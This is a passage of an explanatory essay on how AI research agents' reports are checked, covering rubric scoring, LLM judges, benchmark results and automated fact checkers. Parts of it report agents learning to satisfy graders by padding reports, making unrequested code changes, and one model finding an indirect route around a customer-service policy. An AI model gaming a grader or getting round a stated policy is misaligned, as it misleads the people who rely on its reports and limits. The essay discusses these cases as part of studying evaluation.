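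Better tools are making the claims on the page faster to check. In *FactReview* (2026), graduate students reviewing papers unaided found 5.6 issues per paper in 95.6 minutes. With an AI system's report, they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes. The study was small, with 36 papers and ten reviewers, but the difference is large.

Lijo also models how long a person should check. A draft has a defect with probability *q*, and finding a defect that is there takes κ minutes on average. Repairing it takes *R* minutes, and missing it costs *c* minutes later. The best checking time is

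*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

and if *q* is below *q*†, checking does not pay at all. With Lijo's figures of κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, the threshold *q*† is 0.85%. If half of all drafts have a defect, the formula gives about 20 minutes of checking.

If the defect is a missing study that takes five hours to find (κ = 300) and the other figures are unchanged, the threshold *q*† rises to 51%. The authority should then skip the check unless an important omission is more likely than not. A sensible reader may leave even common omissions unchecked because they take so long to find. But if the omission would waste 100 hours of work, the threshold falls to 5%. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because the model assumes at most one defect and a steady search for it.

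### From a list of countries to a recommendation

How much of the argument applies depends on the request. The three requests below all ask for a description, so the existence of the document is little evidence that the agent achieved its goal. The requests differ in which of the argument's other premises they satisfy.

| Request | Is there a fixed condition? | Is the relevant state within reach? | What does checking cost? |
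|---|---|---|---|
| "List all countries meeting three numerical conditions" | Yes, once the user names a data source and a year | Yes, apart from missing figures | As much as making the list, which is little |
| "Survey the evidence" | In part | Only in part | Little for quotations and sums, a lot for omissions and balance |
| "Tell us what to do" | No | No, as it includes the future | Possibly years, without a final answer |

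The list of countries is almost a planning problem. The United Nations has 193 members, so the world is closed in the planners' sense. If the agent lists 12 of them, the user can confirm those with 36 lookups, three for each country. To confirm that no other country belongs, the user has to find a failed condition for each of the other 181, which is effectively making the list again. The premise about the effort of checking is therefore true here, but it isn't a problem because a spreadsheet can do the work in seconds. The user can then see whether the list matches the data source, though the source may contain errors.

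When the goal is to "survey the evidence", the authority can settle some questions, such as what a cited trial reported, but can only estimate the answers to others, such as how many of the report's 200 claims are true.

The request to "tell us what to do" adds a difficulty that more searching would not remove. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that policies on social problems cannot be meaningfully correct or false. In a passage quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems*, they say that the solver of a "tame" problem knows when the job is done, whereas problems of social policy have no such stopping rule. If the authority bans phones and marks rise, they might have risen anyway, and parents who care more about reaching their children than about marks may still call the advice bad. Even so, a recommendation that rests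 on a study nobody ran is bad on any view of policy, and the authority can find that out by trying to look the study up.

The premises also affect the survey in different ways. If software made every check effortless, the authority could test all 200 claims against their sources, and its estimate would improve a great deal. But the authority would still lack a complete list of trials to compare the report with and an agreed condition for a good survey.

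## Lists of requirements as a substitute for a goal condition

The school authority has no formal goal for its survey, but it can write a rubric that lists what a good survey of phone bans should contain, then check the 60 pages against it. Each requirement, or criterion, has a weight, and a report's score is the sum of the weights of the requirements it meets.

A rubric is fixed in advance, like a planner's goal condition, but a report can miss some of the criteria and still score well.

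### Writing and scoring a rubric

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents 101 research requests with 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 for each request. One person drafted each request and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both people were satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The writers had strong backgrounds in science or engineering and chose familiar subjects, but were not specialists in each one.

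Some criteria come directly from the request. If it asks for a comparison and a recommendation, the report must contain both. Other criteria are implicit and cover points that the request doesn't mention but a well-informed reader would expect, such as side effects in a report on a medical treatment. The rest concern how well the report combines its sources, whether its references are appropriate, how clearly it is written, and whether it follows instructions about format and tone.

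Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted +4 or +5 are mandatory, and a report that fails one is fundamentally flawed. Weights from +1 to +3 mark optional qualities. Negative weights mark faults, with −4 and −5 for errors that make the report harmful or invalidate its reasoning.

An LLM judge compares the report with each criterion and returns one of three verdicts: satisfied (*m* = 1), partially satisfied (*m* = 0.5) or not satisfied (*m* = 0). For a negative criterion, "satisfied" means that the report has the fault. With *n* criteria, the score is

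*S* = (*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*m*ₙ) / *W*⁺

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *W*⁺ is the sum of the positive weights alone. A report that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 100%.

Suppose the authority writes seven criteria and receives reports from two agents:

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers attainment in secondary schools | +5 | Met | Met |
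| Separates randomised trials from other comparisons | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Compares lesson-time bans with all-day bans | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Estimates what enforcement costs | +3 | Met | Met |
| Gives results for low-attaining pupils | +2 | Not met | Met |
| Opens with a one-page summary | +2 | Met | Met |
| Treats a non-randomised study as proof of an effect | −4 | No | No |

The positive weights add up to 20. Report A earns 5 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 15 and Report B earns 5 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 15, so both score 75%. But Report B fails a mandatory criterion. The authority could read all of it without learning whether any of the studies randomly assigned schools to a ban, which it needs to know before paying for its own trial.

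If Report B also presented the American study of phone pouches as proof that bans raise marks, it would lose 4 points and score 55%, but only because whoever wrote the list had included that fault.

The simplest remedy is to report the mandatory criteria separately. Sharma and colleagues separate them in their analysis and warn that a score of 60% could reflect either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish, but their formula only gives mandatory criteria larger weights.

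### Meeting most criteria and meeting all of them

A stricter rule, much closer to a planner's goal test, counts a document as a success only if it meets every criterion. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey AI, uses this rule. Each task consists of a closed set of documents and a brief request like those a law firm partner sends to an associate. Experts wrote 23 to 194 criteria per task (median 56), and an LLM judge marks each one pass or fail.

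The two ways of counting give very different results for the same work. In Anthropic's September 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the criteria on average, but met all of them on only 19.09% of 1,235 tasks. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic tested in July, met 93.74% of the criteria on average and met all of them on 23.58% of the tasks.

If Fable 5.1's failures were spread at random, it would meet every criterion in a 56-criterion task about 0.5% of the time (0.9081⁵⁶). The actual rate is about 40 times higher, so the failures must cluster, with none in some documents and many in others. An average of 91% is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular document is complete.

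Under the strict rule, one wrong verdict can fail a perfect document. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that a document meets, a perfect document judged on 56 criteria would pass only 57% of the time (0.99⁵⁶). Some of the tasks marked incomplete may therefore be the result of judging errors, and others may have failed on something trivial. A sensible compromise would be for the authority to require every mandatory criterion and use the score only to compare reports that pass.

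### What research agents score

In the 2025 scores from *ResearchRubrics*, Google's agent received 67.7%, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Without partial credit, the figures fell to 61.5%, 59.7% and 48.7%. The agents did well on facts the request explicitly asked for. Sharma and colleagues attribute 45–50% of all failures to implicit requirements and to combining sources, although a later passage gives the same range for implicit requirements alone. Most failures on implicit requirements involved optional criteria. Scores were also lower when a request needed more reasoning steps that depended on earlier ones.

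An agent has more chances to fail in this way when a request leaves much unstated, as the authority's single sentence does. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) removed as much of this ambiguity as they could. They asked two research agents for clarifying questions about each of 100 requests, and experts used the questions to rewrite the requests. GPT-5 then drafted a checklist for each request, and people corrected it. The checklist for a request about the American market for enterprise AI services has nine items, including "Does the report provide the market size for 2024 and 2025?"

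A report with the wrong market size could pass that item, because the checklist tests only whether the report addresses each part of the request, not whether the answer is true. On this measure Grok-4 Heavy scored 89.3% and Open Deep Research 65.3%. Open Deep Research nevertheless had the highest average across four measures (this one, presentation, consistency and missing citations). Grok-4 Heavy also had no clear lead over it in depth of analysis.

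*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, includes more criteria about facts. Its 100 tasks began as difficult requests that people had sent to Perplexity's own research agent. A model rewrote them, often adding a great deal. One string of phrases about industrial automation, robots and government initiatives became a four-part assignment about Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, with named companies and preferred sources. The developers also removed tasks if experts would not agree on what a good answer looks like. The scores therefore measure how agents handle a careful brief, and may overstate how well they handle a vague one.

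Each *DRACO* task has 39.3 criteria on average, and about half concern factual accuracy. Domain experts wrote the criteria with help from a language model. If Perplexity's agent then scored above 90% on a task, the experts had to revise the task or its rubric, which happened to about 45% of the tasks. Penalties reach −500 for dangerous medical recommendations, enough to cancel most or all of a report's other points. Any total below zero counts as zero.

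In *DRACO*'s early 2026 results, Perplexity's agent scored highest at 70.5%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools (59.8%) and Google's agent (59.0%). Perplexity was grading its own product, though the rule about scores above 90% would, if anything, have made the benchmark harder for that product.

Scores have since risen, and by mid-2026 the top result on Steel.dev's leaderboard was 86.4%, from an Anthropic model. The leaderboard also lists Claude Mythos Preview at 83.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 77.7%. These figures suggest steady progress within Anthropic's models, but the difference between 70.5% and 86.4% is not a reliable measure of improvement because the judge changed. *DRACO* used Gemini 3 Pro as its main judge, but that model is no longer available, and Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 instead.

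### How reliable the judge is

*DRACO* tested the effect of changing the judge by having three models grade the same systems with the same rubrics:

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 50.4% | 75.5% |
| Google's agent | 59.0% | 37.8% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI's agent, running on o3 | 52.1% | 31.7% | 49.4% |
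| Claude Opus 4.5 with search tools | 46.7% | 31.9% | 58.7% |

The leading system's score varies by 25 points depending on the judge. *DRACO* describes the ranking as stable, which is true of the top four of its seven systems but not of the last two in this table. OpenAI's agent leads Claude Opus 4.5 by about five points with Gemini as the judge and trails it by about nine with Claude Sonnet.

Claude Sonnet may favour reports by a related model, or it may apply some criteria differently. GPT-5.2 shows no similar preference for OpenAI's agent, and three judges are too few to settle the question. The possible bias is still a reason for caution about scores from a company that grades its models with another of its own.

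When Gemini, the main judge, graded the same reports five times, its scores varied by only a few tenths of a point. But a judge can make the same mistake each time, so its verdicts also need to be compared with human ones.

Sharma and colleagues collected human verdicts on 303 reports and measured agreement with macro F1. For each possible verdict, they calculated the judge's precision and recall, treating the human verdict as correct, and combined the two into one number:

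F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of these numbers over the possible verdicts. Unlike simple agreement, it is always low for a judge that gives every criterion the same verdict. If people mark 80% of criteria as met, a judge that always answers "met" agrees with them 80% of the time. Its F1 is 0.89 for "met" but 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is 0.44.

The real judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 when they had to choose between "met" and "not met", and between 0.53 and 0.57 when they could also choose "partially met". Judges and people often disagree about when to give partial credit, so the third option may not make the measurement finer.

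Small changes in the wording of criteria also affect agreement. Adding a few examples to each criterion raised agreement on Google's reports from 0.733 to 0.760. Letting a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it from 0.760 to 0.564, probably because the rewriting changed what some criteria meant.

It also helps to give the judge a narrow task. Wang and colleagues found that judges asked to give a whole report one rating agreed with people less than 60% of the time. Judges that had formed a good overall impression rarely checked for individual errors. With checklists, counts of specific errors and side-by-side comparisons, agreement ranged from 82% for finding contradictions to 100% for coverage, with 98.3% for presentation.

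Even a narrow question can require knowledge that the judge lacks. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, studied this with 50 report-writing tasks based on difficult exam questions in 13 fields. They applied the same 101 rubric items to every report. For each task, an expert in the field also wrote guidance for the judge, listing what an adequate report should contain as statements that the judge could check. (*DEER* separately checks claims against their sources.)

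Specialists rated 45 of the reports, and Han and colleagues correlated the specialists' ratings with those of five LLM judges. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.

| What the judge received | Correlation with specialists | Agreement among the five judges |
|---|---|---|
| A request for one overall assessment | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Broad headings such as "analytical soundness" | 0.67 | 0.32 |
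| The 101 rubric items | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| The items and the expert's guidance | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Two specialists' judgments correlated at 0.81. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

The 101 items alone did no better than asking for an overall assessment. A judge given an item about logical gaps can still miss a gap that only a physicist would notice. The expert's guidance names the physics the report should contain, which gives the judge something specific to look for. In the authority's case, a useful hint might be that a study of pouches in schools that chose to buy them cannot separate the effect of the pouches from the effect of being the kind of school that buys them.

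Length may influence judges too. In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's agents tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28, so length would account for only 6–8% of the variation in scores. The link may be legitimate, since a longer report has room to meet more criteria. Sharma and colleagues could not rule out that judges prefer length itself. Testing that would require an experiment that varies the length and keeps the content the same.

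Comparisons between agents show no such advantage for longer reports. OpenAI's agent averaged about 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) per *DRACO* task and scored 52.1%, while the top-scoring version of Perplexity's agent used about 8,800. Wang and colleagues also found that the agents with the longest reports were not consistently the best.

Grading sometimes fails for mechanical reasons. In earlier *DRACO* runs, Anthropic's models had to put markers around the final report. They occasionally omitted them, and complete reports scored as if they were empty.

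A benchmark can tolerate many random mistakes by the judge because it averages thousands of verdicts. The authority has one report and perhaps 30 verdicts, so it should itself check those on mandatory criteria.

### What the author of a rubric does not know

If a rubric's author has never heard of a 2023 trial, no criterion will require it, and a report that omits it can score 100%.

A rubric's author can also fail to foresee a good answer. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of a customer service test in which the correct response under the rubric was to refuse certain changes. The model found an indirect way to make them, and the benchmark marked this as a failure. Anthropic's blog post praised it as creative problem solving, but the model's documentation called it exploiting a loophole. The model stopped when the policy stated that the changes were not allowed by any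 route. The rubric alone couldn't show which description was right, because that depended on what the policy's writer had wanted.

The problem is smaller when the person writing the list can read everything relevant, which nobody can do for all the research on phone bans. The Legal Agent Benchmark supplies a closed set of documents, so a careful lawyer can find every clause that the answer should mention.

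An author who doesn't know what the search should find can still write criteria about the method, such as "lists the databases searched and the dates" or "reports any randomised trial, or explains how the agent looked for one". A report that meets these criteria may still have missed a trial, but the reader has more information for judging the search.

Criteria about particular facts also go out of date, so rubric writers often have to choose between a criterion that tests whether a claim is true and one that lasts. A 2022 rubric that requires a report to say no trial exists will penalise a report that found the 2023 trial. Wang and colleagues' question about whether the report gives a market size will still make sense next year, but any number satisfies it.

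### Requests that come without a rubric

Unlike a benchmark task, the authority's request doesn't come with a rubric, and writing one takes time. *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per request, and *LiveResearchBench* took more than 1,500 hours, or 15 per request. Those totals include choosing and reviewing the requests, so a single rubric for private use would take less time. But even a few hours is a lot of preparation for a report that an agent writes in 20 minutes.

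A general rubric such as the 101 items in *DEER* can be reused for each request without changes. But the improvement in Han and colleagues' experiment came from guidance that experts wrote separately for each task, and a one-off request has no such guidance.

A language model could draft the rubric in seconds, but it may share the agent's blind spots. If the agent takes "phone ban" to mean a ban during lessons, a rubric from the same model may make the same assumption. The report would then score well despite omitting all-day bans. Sharma and colleagues had people write every criterion from scratch because a reviewer who starts from a model's draft may be biased towards the criteria already in it.

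Wang and colleagues accepted that risk but reduced it. They collected clarifying questions from two companies' agents, since one model might overlook something, and then had several groups of people check the requests and checklists.

Results in mathematics are more encouraging. Anthropic had a model write rubrics for the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and checked them against published solutions. Three models judged 24 proofs by Claude Opus 5, four for each problem, and accepted all of them. Human experts graded one proof per problem and gave each full marks. The judges therefore did not reject good proofs, but since all six proofs the experts graded were correct, there is little evidence that the judges would reject an incorrect one. A survey of phone bans also has no published solution to check its rubric against.

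A short rubric that the authority writes itself is probably better than a long one it only approves. Five mandatory criteria, written before anyone opens the report, would at least record what the authority wanted at the time. A model can then suggest additions.

### Agents that learn to satisfy the grader

Developers can also train an agent by rewarding it for reports that score well on a rubric. The agent then learns whatever raises the score, which may be better research or may be habits that the judge rewards but that don't help the reader.

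On average, a *DRACO* task has 20.1 criteria that reward a correct fact and only 0.4 that penalise a factual fault. A report earns points for each extra statement that matches a criterion, but usually loses none for a false statement that no criterion anticipates. An agent trained on such a rubric would have good reason to include every fact that might earn points, even doubtful ones.

A coding agent's score can depend heavily on what the grader penalises. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the software company Cognition, fails any change to a file outside the task, even a helpful one. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored best on it at medium effort. At higher effort, the model solved more of the problems but also made more small, unrequested changes, and its overall score fell. Most rubrics for research reports contain few such penalties, so padding would seldom lower the score.

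Scores on the 2026 benchmarks fit this worry. In *DRACO*, the version of Perplexity's agent with the highest overall score earned 90.3% for presentation but 67.9% for factual accuracy. In *DEER*, dedicated research agents scored between 7.1 and 7.7 out of 10 for format and style, but between 4.1 and 4.7 for fulfilling the request. Training against graders could produce such gaps, but they could also arise because a tidy report is easier to write than a correct one. Neither benchmark compared an agent trained on its rubric with one that wasn't, so the scores are consistent with either explanation.

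Keeping some tasks secret guards against a model memorising the criteria. On 120 legal tasks that Harvey AI had not published, Fable 5.1 met 93.3% of the criteria and fully completed 16.7% of the tasks. Both figures are close to those for the public tasks, though the test setup differed. The model evidently had not just memorised the public criteria. But an LLM judge also grades the secret tasks, so a model that had learned what such judges score highly would do well on both sets.

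Detecting that requires people, so a developer could have specialists grade a sample of reports from before and after training, without showing them the judge's scores. If the judge's scores rise but the specialists' don't, the agent has learned to satisfy the judge without getting better at research.

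## Checking whether the statements in a report are true

A rubric can miss false statements, so somebody has to check the authority's 200 claims directly to learn how many are true.

False claims get into a report in several ways. Yu and colleagues describe agents that find too little evidence for a section the user asked for and fill the gap from the model's memory. Other agents find two sources that conflict and rely on whichever they found first.

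Most automatic checkers use a procedure from 2023. They split the text into claims, search for evidence on each one, determine whether the evidence supports it, and report the share of supported claims.

### Split, search, judge and count

The procedure began with biographies. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, noticed that one sentence often mixes right and wrong information. Sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them were mixed in this way. Min and colleagues therefore split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and looked up every fact in Wikipedia. If *A* is the list of atomic facts in a text and *C* is the chosen source, then

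factual precision = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*)

The formula measures truth only as far as *C* is right and complete. It also assumes that nobody would dispute whether *C* supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that *C* does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but research on phone bans does not, since studies disagree and some claims matter far more to the authority than others.

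People did the first round of scoring, which cost $4 per biography. They found that 42.5% of InstructGPT's statements were supported, compared with 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity's product, which could search the web. Precision fell towards the end of each text and was lower for less famous people. These systems are obsolete, but the pattern may still matter because a long report on a narrow subject resembles the harder cases.

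Two checkers from 2024 replaced Wikipedia with web search. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, splits a text, rewrites vague references such as "he", drops claims it classes as irrelevant, and searches Google for the rest. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, complained that SAFE extracts too much, including "3.2 is a number". Their own checker, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or a state that evidence could confirm or refute. It works in four steps:

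1. **Split.** A language model reads one sentence, with up to three sentences before it and one after, and writes out the verifiable claims.
2. **Search.** The claim itself becomes a Google query. VeriScore keeps up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet.
3. **Judge.** A model decides whether those results support the claim.
4. **Count.** The number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims gives the precision.

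VeriScore then combines precision with a reward for length, which rises with the number of supported claims up to the number in a typical answer. Song and colleagues call this reward recall, but it does not measure how much of the topic the text covers. Ten true claims about the price of phone pouches would earn the same reward as ten about attainment.

A claim that fails the check may still be true. Three people compared 320 claims with the search results and found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases under the label "unsupported". A true claim therefore gets the same label as a false one if the search finds nothing about it.

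Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested VeriScore in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Splitting the same text into claims twice produced identical lists less than half the time. Checking the same biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results lowered precision by about 20 points.

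The final count can also mislead, because a true claim raises the score even if it is irrelevant to the question. In the same study, over a third of the longer biographies contained irrelevant claims, and removing them lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. The ratio is still used for research agents, for example in *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark of everyday search tasks.

### What splitting does to a sentence

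Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give an example in which a sentence describes a podcast episode about electric vehicles. The host's free-market views clash with a guest's support for government regulations. A splitter may reduce the second half to

"John Smith supports government regulations."

A checker that searches for this claim may find that Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare, and mark the claim false. The original sentence was only about electric vehicles, so nothing the checker found contradicts it.

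To measure the effect, Metropolitansky and Larson wrote a second version of each extracted claim with as much context restored as possible, then checked both versions. They compared four splitting methods, each with two search setups. In every combination, between 11.5% and 13.5% of claims received a different verdict with the context restored. In most of these cases, the short claim had passed and the full one failed. At those rates, splitting would change 23 to 27 of the authority's 200 verdicts.

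Claimify, which splits text into separate claims, adds missing context in brackets and leaves a sentence alone if it cannot determine what the sentence means. In its developers' own tests, it had the lowest rate of changed verdicts with Google results, but only by a small margin.

Some sentences can't be split into separate claims without losing their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A checker can confirm that the impeachment happened, but the sentence is about what it led to. A report on phone bans has many sentences like this, because "marks rose after the ban" and "marks rose because of the ban" split into nearly the same claims.

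Splitting less can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when a splitter left a compound statement whole, the checker tended to accept it on partial evidence. For example, a checker might accept "Bans raise marks in primary and secondary schools" based on a study of primary schools alone. As a compromise, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes searching for evidence on each part separately but scoring that evidence against the full sentence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature it reviewed that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

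### Why "no errors" is a poor standard

Suppose that each of the 200 claims has a 95% chance of being true, and that the claims are independent. The probability that all of them are true is

0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 28,500. For an even chance of a flawless report, each claim would need to be 99.65% likely to be true.

Errors in real reports cluster, whereas the formula assumes they are independent. If an agent misreads one study and cites it in eight places, it makes eight errors at once. For the same average number of errors, clustering leaves more reports with none, so the true probability of a flawless report is higher than the formula gives. It will still usually be low for 60 pages on a disputed subject, even with a human author.

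Requiring zero errors would reject nearly every report, including useful ones. It would also treat a wrong page number as seriously as a wrong answer to the main question. The authority learns more by estimating how many claims are false and checking the few that its decision depends on.

### DeepFact

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether checkers designed for short, general claims also work on research reports. It used 944 claims from 20 reports. Five reports were for development, and the other 15 supplied 621 test claims in fields such as education, public health and control theory. OpenAI's and Google's agents wrote some of the reports, and an open agent wrote the rest.

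Each claim is a complete sentence, and the checker also receives the whole report. It must give one of three labels:

- **Supported:** at least one source supports every factual part of the sentence, and no equally credible source contradicts any part.
- **Contradictory:** a reliable source refutes at least one part, and no equally strong evidence supports that part.
- **Inconclusive:** nothing refutes the sentence, but the evidence for at least one part is missing, weak or conflicting.

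Huang and colleagues also built a checking agent, DeepFact-Eval, which works in five steps:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the claim means in context.
2. It plans several different search queries.
3. It retrieves documents through Google and summarises them.
4. It asks each document specific questions about details that the summary may have left out.
5. It either starts another round of searching or gives a verdict with its reasons.

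This procedure differs from SAFE and VeriScore mainly in its fourth step. SAFE and VeriScore judge a claim from search snippets, but a snippet may show only that a paper is about phones and marks, while the number needed to check the claim is in the results section.

Huang and colleagues merged "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported" for scoring. The table shows how often each checker matched the final label and what it would cost to check the authority's 200 claims. FIRE is a 2025 checker that keeps searching until its confidence is high enough, and GPT-Researcher is a research agent that Huang and colleagues repurposed as a checker. All the systems except the one in the last row ran on GPT-4.1.

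| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim | Cost for 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | Negligible | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | Negligible | Negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | Negligible | Negligible |
| Answering "supported" every time | About 59% | None | None |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 | $36 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 | $42 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 | $232 |
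| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | Not given | Not given |

The row for a constant answer, which marks every claim as supported, is calculated from the make-up of the test set. Huang and colleagues planted errors in 120 of the 621 claims. Of the other 501, 27.0%, or about 135, were unsupported. That leaves 366 supported claims, or 59% of the total. Working backwards from the published precision and recall gives about 61%. The older checkers all scored below the constant answer.

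These checkers failed by rejecting too many supported claims. SAFE accepted only 41% of them, though 76% of the claims it accepted were supported. The scoring made this worse, because Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if the checker rejected any part of it. A checker that wrongly rejects one true part in ten will reject 34% of true sentences that have four parts. GPT-Researcher had the opposite fault, accepting 99% of the supported claims but also, by the same kind of calculation, more than 70% of the unsupported ones.

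Huang and colleagues chose claims that were central to a report's argument and oversampled those that another checker had flagged, so the 27.0% is not an estimate of how much of an ordinary report is wrong. The authority can't use it to predict 54 errors among its 200 claims.

DeepFact-Eval's test results can be used to estimate how many of its flags would be false alarms. On the test set, it rejected 12% of supported claims and caught a little under 80% of unsupported ones. Suppose that 190 of the authority's 200 claims are true. If those rates carried over, DeepFact-Eval would flag about 22 true claims and eight false ones. A person who reviewed all 30 would find most of the errors, but most of the flags would be false alarms. About two false claims would remain among the 170 that passed.

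The full check would cost $232, at least 77 times what Google charges for its agent to write a report. Checking claims in groups of ten saves $190 because the checking agent can reuse what it has read, but accuracy falls by seven points. These prices are from December 2025 and will soon be out of date.

### How specialists did

Huang and colleagues needed correct labels for the test claims, so they recruited PhD students to check reports in their own specialities. Each student wrote research questions on subjects they had published on and picked the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. There were 15 reports in total, which implies that only five students took part.

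About a quarter of the claims each specialist saw were hidden tests with known answers. Some were true sentences stating a narrow, cited fact, but most contained a planted error. For example, the editors swapped the findings of two papers, changed a rate of one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300, and described a factor that was "among" the causes of better listening scores as the primary one. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and had to pass them to receive full pay.

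Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Huang and colleagues conclude that expert labels are unreliable for this kind of work. That conclusion is fair, but the figure needs careful interpretation because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were planted errors, so answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%.

The result mainly shows how often specialists miss planted errors. They judged 87 hidden claims correctly. If those included all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, and if they included none, they caught 87. The specialists therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, even though they were working in their own field and expecting traps. This doesn't mean they would be wrong about 39% of the claims in an ordinary report, where most claims are true.

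The specialists then reviewed the same claims three more times. Each time, they saw the verdicts and reasons of a stronger checking agent and decided whether to change their labels. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then about 86%, and finally 90.9%.

In the first of those rounds, the agent was right and the specialist wrong on 40 claims, and the specialist switched to the agent's answer on 32 of them. The specialist was right and the agent wrong on 23 claims, and the specialist kept the right answer on 19. Both were wrong on another 16 claims, and the specialist corrected none of them. People were good at deciding between two arguments but did not find errors that neither side had noticed.

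No comparison group rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. A second look alone seems to have done little, since 16 claims remained uncorrected, but an agent that agreed with a mistake may also have discouraged further checking.

The specialists' final labels became the answer key for every claim that was not a hidden test. In the last two rounds, the verdicts they reviewed came from DeepFact-Eval itself, running on GPT-4.1 and then on GPT-5. The answer key may therefore be biased towards DeepFact-Eval's verdicts, which would inflate the 83.4% and 87.2% figures. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the behaviour of the agents involved, and plan further expert reviews.

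Older test sets give some protection against this, because DeepFact-Eval played no part in labelling them. It agreed with the labels on 84.6% of the scientific claims in SciFact and 82.0% of the general claims in Factcheck-Bench, but on only 55% of a sample from ExpertQA. Experts then relabelled 30 of the disputed ExpertQA claims without seeing either verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. Many of the original labels were evidently poor, so agreement with such a set, whether high or low, is a weak measure of accuracy.

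### Checkers from late 2026

Newer checkers mostly improve efficiency. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a small open model to group claims about the same person or event, search only when its confidence is low, and reuse the results. It makes about three searches per text, compared with 107 for SAFE.

Zheng and colleagues also report the share of unsupported claims that each checker wrongly passes, which matters more to a reader than overall accuracy. On one set of human-labelled texts, EAVer passed 36% of the unsupported claims, far fewer than SAFE, which passed 66%. Claude Opus 4.8 without search passed 42%. On their other test set, EAVer passed 42%, slightly more than an earlier trained checker.

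*OpenFC* (2026) describes another trained agent, which searches the open web and averages 70.4% accuracy across six fact-checking benchmarks. Neither figure is comparable with DeepFact-Eval's, because they were measured on different claims. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised DeepFact-Eval's accuracy by four points without changing its steps, so current models would probably raise it further.

Results are much stronger for claims about numbers. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which looks up financial claims in companies' filed data and passes the arithmetic to a solver, a program that tests whether a set of formal statements can all be true. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. This is close to a planner's goal test, and both work because somebody has already put the relevant facts into a formal record. The authority could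 check its own exam statistics this way, but no such record exists for research on phone bans.

### True, supported and accepted

Checkers often report that a claim is "factual", but they may have tested different things: whether the claim is true, whether some text supports it, or whether the field accepts it, meaning that researchers who know the whole literature would agree with it.

A source can support a claim that experts in the field reject. For example, SciFact labels the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer as supported by the abstract of a Swedish study. That study found no convincing link for the gene's common variants, but geneticists treat CHEK2 as a breast cancer gene because a rare variant raises the risk. A checker that reads only the abstract might therefore pass a claim that it should reject after reading the wider literature.

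A checker that stops at the first supporting study can also pass a claim that specialists have since qualified. For example, an influential 2011 study found no increase in serious cardiovascular events among adults taking medication for ADHD, but later studies that followed patients for longer found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease.

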